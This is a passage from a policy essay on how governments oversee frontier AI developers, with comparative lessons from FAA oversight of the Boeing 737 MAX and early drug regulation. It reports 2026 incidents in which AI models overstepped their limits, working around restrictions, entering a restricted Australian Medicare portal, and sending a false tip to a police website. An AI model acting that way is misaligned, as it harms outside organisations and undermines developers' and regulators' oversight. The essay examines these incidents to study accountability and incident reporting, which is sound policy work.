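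The office will usually begin by asking for documents. If these don't show whether a developer is complying, it can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask for access to the source code. A later set of rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), lets the Commission ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves), access to the computers that run it, and every kind of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the company can't see what the evaluators are looking for.

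This is close to what Anthropic gave METR in October, except that Anthropic can't end it at will. The Commission must also check its experts for conflicts of interest, including contracts with any AI developer in the previous twelve months. Accenture, which Anthropic is paying for evaluation work, might have trouble passing that check.

The European Commission also has stronger powers than California. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, or withdraw or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or the public interest and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

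The Commission is accountable for how it uses these powers. Before fining a developer, it must set out its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These rules give developers more protection than Anthropic had in February, when it learned of its punishment from social media.

It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff. When a member of the European Parliament asked about it after the Mythos announcement, 40 of the office's 140 staff were working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 outside scientists advises the office. Forty people can read documents and supervise hired experts, but they would struggle to evaluate several companies' models at once, especially if the models changed every few weeks.

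### Expertise without powers in London

Britain has nearly the opposite arrangement. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is part of a government department and has a budget of about £66 million a year, several times that of the American testing centre. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. In April 2026, within days of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, it published its own test results for the model, which few governments could have done so quickly. Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of its ten attempts.

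But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or to block its release. Developers cooperate because the tests are useful to them and because refusing would look bad. If the institute found that a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the developer and ministers, and ministers would then have to look for a law that applied.

| Authority | What it may see | What it may order | What it has done |
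|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's testing centre and the federal hacking tests | Whatever developers agree to show | Nothing | Tested models by agreement; officials finalised the hacking tests in August 2026 |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Documents and testimony about possible harm to consumers | An end to unfair or deceptive practices | Sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 |
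| California (SB 53) | Safety plans, incident reports and quarterly summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation, through a court | In force since January 2026; first public summary of incidents due in 2027 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same, plus a register of developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Documents, models, weights, code and staff-level tools | Safety measures, restriction, withdrawal or recall; large fines | Requested information in October 2026; preparing formal investigations |
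| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever developers agree to show | Nothing | Tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 |

### Eleven days' revenue

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

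OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13.1 billion in 2025, the last full financial year. Three per cent of that is $393 million. A decision in 2027 would use the figure for 2026, which will be higher.

The maximum fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue is about eleven days' revenue. For OpenAI that would be about $390 million, or roughly 1.3 per cent of the $30 billion it was seeking, at a minimum, from investors in September. The company would notice a fine of that size. But if it saw only a one in ten chance of being caught and fined that much, the expected cost would be about $39 million, which might be less than the cost of delaying an important model. California's maximum of $1 million for a violation is about forty minutes of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

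The Commission's power to withdraw a model is a much stronger threat than a fine, because a ban lasts until the Commission is satisfied. The fine may be more useful for getting information, because the maximum is the same for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as for breaking the Act's safety rules. A developer therefore has less to gain from hiding a problem.

### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

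The agent incidents of 2026 tested what governments could find out. The most serious one for a government happened in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal holding statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

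The model had reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026).

The Australian public learned of the incident in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations. Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses officials' emails and texts to show that there were also delays within the Australian government.

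Anthropic had similar problems with American authorities. On 9 October it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it did little harm, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

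| Incident | When it happened | When the company understood it | When outsiders were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | May to July | July, although engineers saw some of the traffic in May | July |
| OpenAI model and the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The Australian government on 10 September; the public in late September |
| Claude and three outside organisations | Before the end of July | Late July, after Anthropic searched its test records | The public in late July |
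| Claude and the Philadelphia police website | July | Within about two months | About two months after the event |
| Claude and US government agency websites | Before 9 October | By 9 October | The public on 9 October |

A company can report an incident late because it has not noticed it or because it has noticed and not told anyone. Reporting deadlines help only with the second problem. If California's 15 days had run from 18 June, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare incident by 3 July, and New York's 72 hours would have ended on 21 June. But California's 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI's engineers had seen signs of the Hugging Face break-in for weeks before they understood what the signs meant.

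California's law does not clearly cover an incident like the one in Australia either. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits this to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its own developer counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of such a catastrophe. The intrusion into the Medicare portal hurt nobody, so the law would probably have required a report only if the model had deceived its developer in that way.

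Even then, OpenAI would have reported to California. Kwon and Casper explain that the state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list, so California gives Australia no right to be told about an intrusion into Australian systems.

The federal tests would not have helped much. They might have shown that OpenAI's model was good at hacking, which OpenAI already knew because it was testing the model for that ability. The UK institute could have learned about the incident only if OpenAI had chosen to tell it.

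Still, these episodes led to more questions than the companies' earlier safety promises had. According to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The FTC sent its demands, and the European Commission began to use its new powers. This put real pressure on the companies, but it came after they had disclosed most of the incidents themselves. The authorities were asking about events they already knew of. It is hard to say how many others there were, and the EU's scientific advisers have warned that many may go unreported.

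### Does the law reach a laboratory?

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given documents to the European Commission, which judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In October the Commission sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the first requests went to the developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

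The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It wants to know more about the break-ins and whether they affected organisations in the EU. In early December a spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

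The Act may not apply, because it excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The European Commission's guidance in *Scope and objectives* repeats this exclusion without mentioning escapes. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters did not have escaping agents in mind.

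A Commission official gave Euronews a different reading of the Act, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission won't enforce the Act while a model is being tested, but it can once the model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so on this reading the Act covers OpenAI's incident.

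The comparison supports giving someone the power to investigate, but it doesn't show that the Act gives the Commission that power. An accident hardly seems to count as putting a product on the market. It may be a stronger argument that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. The companies can also point out that the summer's incidents happened before the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August.

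The Commission might have more success with another argument that Stanciuc reports, that the incidents showed a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell advanced models in Europe and must manage their risks. If an escaped agent was running on one of these models, or a closely related one, the Commission could ask why the developer had not foreseen the danger. The argument would not help with an entirely new model, which may be the most dangerous kind to test.

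If the Commission loses, a developer could test a model too dangerous to sell without having to explain to the AI Office if it escaped. Europe would have to rely on ordinary hacking laws, which mostly punish people who intended to break in. If the Commission wins, companies will have to treat containment as a duty under the Act, at least when Europeans could be affected.

### Why rules about release miss internal use

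The dispute over testing is part of a wider problem with internal deployment. Safety rules usually apply when a company sells something, which worked reasonably well for products that could hurt people only after leaving the factory. But an AI model can write its developer's software, run experiments and help design the next model for months before any customer sees it.

Kwon and Casper, who compared the American and European rules as of January 2026, argue that a company's internal use of a model can be riskier than a public release. Companies sometimes give staff versions of a model that don't refuse any request. They may also let the model read private code, change other systems or start new training runs, which they would be unlikely to let a customer's chatbot do.

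Regulators also learn less about internal use, because a model that stays inside the company has no customers to complain about it, no outside researchers to test it and no competitors to look for its faults. Yet a regulator may have to know that a model exists, and how powerful it is, before it can demand information about it. New York's register will only partly solve this problem, because it will show which companies are developing frontier models but not which models they are using internally.

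It can also be hard to say when internal use begins. California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. Suppose a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it on the company's own code and connecting it to more tools. No single change seems important enough to report, but by March the model can do much more. The state will learn this only if the company mentions it in the next quarterly summary.

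The EU's position is better, but still uncertain. The Act applies to an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that this includes internal deployment, and that the research exemption applies only before deployment. On that reading, using a model to speed up the development of commercial products would fall under the Act, but a model built purely for scientific research would still be exempt.

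This reading fits the text, but no court has confirmed it. Most of the leading developers' internal work happens in the United States, so the Commission would probably still have to show that a system was in use in the EU or that people there were using its output.

Developers also have to report less about models they use only internally. Those that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice must report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. But they have to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model's abilities only when they put it on the market. Before that, the office mostly sees a general description of how the company manages risk. The July rules allow the office to ask for the access that employees have, which would show it far more, but it first has to know that there is something to ask about.

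A regulator could deal with part of this problem by making developers report every model above a certain level of ability, including those they do not plan to sell, which would give it a list to work from. The companies would object that this exposes trade secrets and burdens ordinary research. If the threshold were too low, a small office would receive more reports than it could handle. A threshold based on ability would also be hard to apply, since developers often find out what a model can do only after using it for a while.

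### Home state, large market and everyone else

The United States could learn almost anything about its own AI developers if it chose to, because their staff, records and most important computers are within reach of its courts and police. But it has no regular procedure for safety, so it alternates between voluntary tests and sudden orders. Officials are also reluctant to make the tests compulsory because they want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones.

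The EU has the procedure, but the companies are based elsewhere. Its leverage comes from its market of about 450 million people, which gives developers that want to sell there a good reason to cooperate. But the EU can't easily search an office in San Francisco or stop a model that runs only there. Banning a model from the EU would also hurt European businesses that rely on it. Companies can use this dependence to put pressure on the EU by withholding their models. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

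Britain is somewhere in between. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could give the AI Security Institute the right to inspect at least one leading developer in Britain. Britain depends on the other developers to cooperate voluntarily.

Australia had no leading AI developer, and its market was too small to put much pressure on one. Prime Minister Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive. Australian police could also investigate the break-in as a crime, but the logs and the engineers were in the United States, so the police would have needed help from OpenAI or the American government.

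## Aviation: relying on the manufacturer's own engineers

In the years of the 737 MAX airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about as many people overseeing Boeing as the EU's AI Office has working on AI safety. It coped by letting about 1,500 of Boeing's own employees make official safety findings on its behalf. This arrangement, called delegated certification, gives a regulator the help of experts it could not easily hire, but it also means that those experts judge the work of the company that pays them.

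Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The fullest account of how the FAA approved the aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and judged both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but government auditors later confirmed many of the main facts.

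### How an airliner gets its certificate

A manufacturer can't sell an airliner in the United States until the FAA has approved the design. This takes years and goes roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which covers the design. A new version of an existing aircraft needs only an amended certificate.
2. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply. The FAA can add conditions for features that the rules did not foresee, and it can excuse a new version of an old aircraft from some modern rules.
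3. The manufacturer writes plans for showing that each part of the design meets the rules. The FAA decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
4. The manufacturer does the tests and analyses. An FAA engineer or a delegate checks the results and finds that the design complies, or that it doesn't.
5. FAA pilots fly the aircraft, and a separate FAA group decides what training airline pilots will need.
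6. The FAA issues the type certificate. It approves the factory separately, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.

The manufacturer has to show that a design complies with the regulations before the FAA can find that it does. Regulators in other countries usually rely on much of the FAA's work instead of repeating it, so the FAA's decisions also affect passengers there.

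### Who pays the delegates and who picks them

The FAA has used delegates for more than 50 years, and other countries' regulators use them too. Originally the FAA appointed each delegate, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created a programme that authorised whole companies instead. Boeing then chose its own delegates with little FAA involvement, and also paid and supervised them. Boeing managers and senior advisers acted as intermediaries between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, partly because the specialists had been getting too many questions.

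One engineer who worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they made decisions the FAA would not have made. The engineer thought the new system had removed that check. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegates, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

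The FAA kept the final decision and legal responsibility for it. It was also supposed to review the riskiest and most novel parts of a design itself. It can dismiss a delegate but seldom does, and in one case it took more than three years to act on its doubts.

In practice, the FAA delegated more as a project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. In 2018, according to FAA figures, four manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing regimes and classed aviation among those where public bodies are heavily involved in designing checks, gathering evidence and judging it. That classification describes how the system is formally set up.

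The FAA's Seattle office for Boeing had 45 staff, or one for every 33 delegates. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and six of those were senior. One FAA employee told a staff survey that meetings with Boeing felt like "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". (Only a quarter of the staff answered the survey, and unhappy people may have been keener to reply.)

In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Dan Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do without delegates. Boeing alone had revenue of $101 billion in 2018, so a fee on manufacturers could have covered the cost. Finding the people would have been harder, since most of those who understand a new aircraft well enough to judge it helped design it.

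### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing addressed this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too steeply into the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. It did this without any command from the pilots, most of whom did not know MCAS existed.

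The first version of MCAS could operate only at high speed, in conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, pushing the nose down again after pilots had corrected it. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two.

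Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated. A pilot could also stop it by pulling back on the stick.

The 737 MAX team had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need expensive simulator training. In June 2013 Boeing employees noted that if they called MCAS a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS inside the company and to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA approved the plan.

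At about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the more powerful MCAS. At 11:16 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

### What the delegates knew

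Boeing says it told the FAA several times about the wider speed range, and FAA test pilots flew with the new version. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2020) compiled a timeline of the approval and found that word of the change had not reached the people who most needed it. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change. Key FAA engineers and the staff responsible for pilot training said they had not known about it.

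The FAA at first kept responsibility for the two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It handed one to Boeing's delegates in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, shortly before it approved the aircraft. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on particular issues with the 737 MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

Boeing's delegates knew more. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled with repeated MCAS activation, another delegate raised the problem. A colleague replied that it was probably not a safety issue, although a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time" end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

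At least four delegates also knew that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The Boeing pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing kept the result in its internal documents for years, but neither the company nor the delegates passed it on, because no rule required them to.

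So the manufacturer's engineers who acted for the FAA found the main weaknesses years before the crashes, but their findings did not reach the FAA. Even if they had, a large project produces thousands of technical concerns, and FAA engineers might have accepted the same reassurances that satisfied the manufacturer's engineers. But a review team that included foreign regulators thought the FAA would probably have seen the danger if its specialists had fully understood MCAS.

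The Department of Transportation inspector general's second report, in 2021, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still badly misunderstood MCAS. It also concluded that the delegation system did not make delegates independent enough. Senior Republicans on the House committee had already stressed that officials followed the process in *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020), although they accepted that the FAA and Boeing had to rethink some assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of the individual officials but a poor one of the process, since two aircraft that complied with the rules crashed.

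### Grounded everywhere else first

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA reminded pilots how to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself. Boeing began work on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

In December FAA staff estimated that without a fix, there would be about 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet, even if 99 out of 100 pilots responded correctly. They assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a lifespan of 30 years. The House committee called the decision to let the aircraft keep flying a gamble with public safety.

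The estimated short-term risk helps to explain the decision. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. At that rate, even the 387 aircraft in service by March would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of a crash between them in the seven months before the expected fix. But this estimate assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail, and a simulator test that Boeing had not shared gave reason to doubt that. If ten in 100 had failed, the chance of a crash would have been roughly ten times higher.

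Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. That evening the FAA announced that its review gave "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed officials that the two flights that crashed had followed similar paths, and told them about a part found at the crash site that was consistent with an MCAS failure. New satellite data also suggested that the crashes were similar. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon.

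Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe to get it approved, but after approval the FAA wanted data showing that it was dangerous before grounding it. Much of that data came from Boeing. Foreign regulators had no better evidence, but they were willing to ground the aircraft until somebody explained the crashes. They also had leverage, because airlines outside the United States operated 313 of the 387 aircraft. Some may have had other motives. China, for example, was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a rival airliner.

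The grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego. Boeing eventually had to do more than correct MCAS. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists seven safety issues and describes tests of new software that used two flight control computers at once. But staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that, even during this work, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

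### What Congress changed

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021) notes that the House investigation led to a bipartisan law. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation, but the FAA now has to approve the delegates who make engineering findings on airliners, and gives them an adviser at the agency. They may talk to the FAA directly, and a manager who interferes with their work can be fined.

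Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a command from the pilots, and about any changes to that system. Hiding such information can be a crime. For the most critical features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates any work on them. These rules would have covered the expansion of MCAS and probably the ten-second test.

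The law did less to change who pays the delegates. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegates to protect them from retaliation, but that managers could still affect their pay and their chances of keeping their jobs in a layoff. In September 2025 the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the delegate had found that it did not meet the standards. This time the delegate had objected and the FAA found out, which is some improvement.

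*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) quoted the inspector general's view that "much work remains". The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) had made 14 recommendations and still lists two as open. One of those two concerns how the FAA should treat new technology in an old design, which was the problem with MCAS.

### Can the country punish its only manufacturer?

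In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA group that decides on pilot training. It did not charge Boeing with building a dangerous aircraft. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement. Of the $2.5 billion Boeing paid, $1.77 billion went to its airline customers and $500 million to the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, equal to about 21 hours of Boeing's 2018 revenue.

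On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ended, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, filled a space for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to make a repair and not put them back, and that Boeing had no record of the work. They blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and the FAA's weak inspections.

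The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly over how it treated diversity in choosing an outside monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors made a new agreement with Boeing, worth about $1.1 billion, with no guilty plea and no monitor. O'Connor doubted that it would make Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe, but he did not think he had the power to force a prosecution, and he dismissed the case that November. Some of the victims' families challenged the dismissal.

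Forkner was the only person to stand trial over the certification, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in 2019 but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

Boeing is the only American company that builds large airliners. It is also one of the country's biggest exporters and a major defence contractor, and a conviction might have put its government contracts at risk. Airlines can't easily replace it, because Airbus, the only other large supplier, has years of orders to fill. Congress has also been reluctant to hurt Boeing. The 2020 law set a deadline after which new aircraft couldn't be certified without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Two versions of the 737 MAX were going to miss it, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements.

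Boeing's importance may explain why the case ended leniently, but so may the risk of losing at trial, which prosecutors cited and Forkner's acquittal made plausible. Still, a judge or prosecutor considering a penalty that could ruin the company has to think about its workers, the airlines and the air force, and Boeing's lawyers know this.

The FAA has had more success with smaller, steadier pressure. After the door plug accident, it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month rather than closing Boeing's factory, and refused to allow any increase until quality improved. For much of 2024, Boeing built fewer than 38 a month because of its own problems and a strike. The cap mattered more from May 2025, when production reached 38 and Boeing wanted to go faster. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025.

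A cap like this is easier to use than a shutdown, because it reduces the company's future sales without stopping deliveries that airlines already expect. Withholding permission has also cost Boeing far more than any court has. Estimates put the direct cost of the 20-month grounding at around $20 billion, about 80 times the 2021 criminal fine. In September 2025, the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million for hundreds of safety violations, including the alleged pressure on the delegate.

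The FAA is also giving Boeing's delegates back some of the authority it took away. In 2019 it stopped them from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Since late September 2025 the delegates have issued the certificates again in alternate weeks, and FAA inspectors issue them in the other weeks. This could be a useful test, because if the inspectors keep finding faults in their weeks that the delegates don't find in theirs, the FAA will have a reason to withdraw the authority again.

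### One death in 90 million flights

Despite all this, flying in the United States is very safe. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on 10 to 11 million flights a year. Elwell gave the rate as one death in 90 million flights and 7 billion passengers. According to the FAA, deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years.

These figures leave out the 346 people who died on the 737 MAX, because both crashes involved foreign airlines. They therefore reflect how well American airlines fly and maintain aircraft more than how well the FAA certifies aircraft. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly credits mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting for the reliable information in industries like aviation. The effect of reporting on safety is hard to separate from that of better engines, navigation and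 training, but the way reporting began shows what it can add.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA had the technical knowledge to understand them and no power to punish anyone. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

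A pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude, for example, sends NASA a report that includes the pilot's name and telephone number. Analysts read it and may call for details. They then return the part of the form that identifies the pilot and remove any other identifying details from the report. NASA warns the FAA or others about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports in a public database.

The pilot also gets limited immunity. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the mistake was not deliberate, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation in the past five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA gives up some punishments but learns about many mistakes that it would never have discovered. The immunity also gives pilots a reason to report quickly, which a company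 without such a promise lacks. Several proposals for reporting AI incidents borrow from this system.

The weakness of NASA's reporting system is that most of its reports come from people who operate aircraft, not from those who design them. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash had made MCAS public, one 737 MAX captain told NASA that the flight manual was "almost criminally insufficient". The delegates' worries from 2015 and 2016 had stayed inside Boeing. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't show how often something happens.

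Somebody also has to act on the information. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators soon found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when aeroplanes and helicopters had come too close there, including 85 serious cases. The FAA had access to this information before the crash, but helicopters kept using the route.

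### Investigators who can't give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents and recommends changes. It can't fine a company, ground an aircraft or write a rule. Congress separated it from the Transportation Department in 1974 because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault, and a regulator should not investigate itself. In the door plug case, for example, the NTSB found fault with the FAA.

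The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it also relies on outside experts. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to take part in an investigation, and their engineers help to examine wreckage and recorders. The companies can suggest conclusions, but NTSB staff do the analysis and the board's members decide the cause. Lawyers and insurers may not take part, and courts can't use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it a little safer for a company to be frank.

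A delegate at Boeing makes findings for the FAA, perhaps without anyone at the agency looking closely. But a Boeing engineer who helps the NTSB investigate an accident works alongside government investigators and parties with rival interests, such as the pilots' union. The wreckage also limits what anyone can plausibly argue. It is probably easier to make good use of a firm's experts after an accident than before one, because everybody already knows something went wrong.

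Companies can still be unhelpful. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained to the Senate that after two months Boeing had still not provided the names of the workers on the door team. Boeing supplied them the same day. In June, after Boeing discussed the investigation with journalists, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the evidence investigators were gathering. The board can also subpoena documents and testimony, so it does not depend entirely on companies' goodwill.

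The board's independence from politicians is less secure. In May 2025 the White House dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, before the end of his term. No more than three of the board's five members may come from one party, but this rule does little to protect its independence if a president can remove members of the other party.

The NTSB's influence comes from publishing its reasoning. The FAA must reply to each recommendation within 90 days and explain any refusal, and the NTSB says recipients act on more than four in five of its recommendations. But the FAA can accept a recommendation and still make the same kind of mistake elsewhere. In 2014 the NTSB reported on battery fires that had grounded Boeing's 787 the year before. It found inadequate tests, flawed technical assumptions and weak FAA oversight of Boeing. The House committee found much the same problems in the approval of the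 737 MAX, which was under way when the NTSB published its report.

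## Medicines: requiring proof before sale

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, also knows less about new products than the companies that make them. But a company must supply the missing information, at its own expense, before it can sell a new drug, and the FDA decides for itself whether the drug is safe rather than delegating the decision to the company's employees. This works well until a drug is approved and much less well afterwards.

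### An elixir without alcohol

In the autumn of 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, as an "elixir". Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. Nobody had tested the mixture on animals, because no law required it. It killed 105 people, according to Wax (1995), *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. FDA inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because an elixir had to contain alcohol and this one did not. The false name was the company's only violation of the law, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

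Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. The law was weaker than it sounds, because a company could start selling if the FDA didn't object to its application within 60 days, and the overworked agency let drugs through by default.

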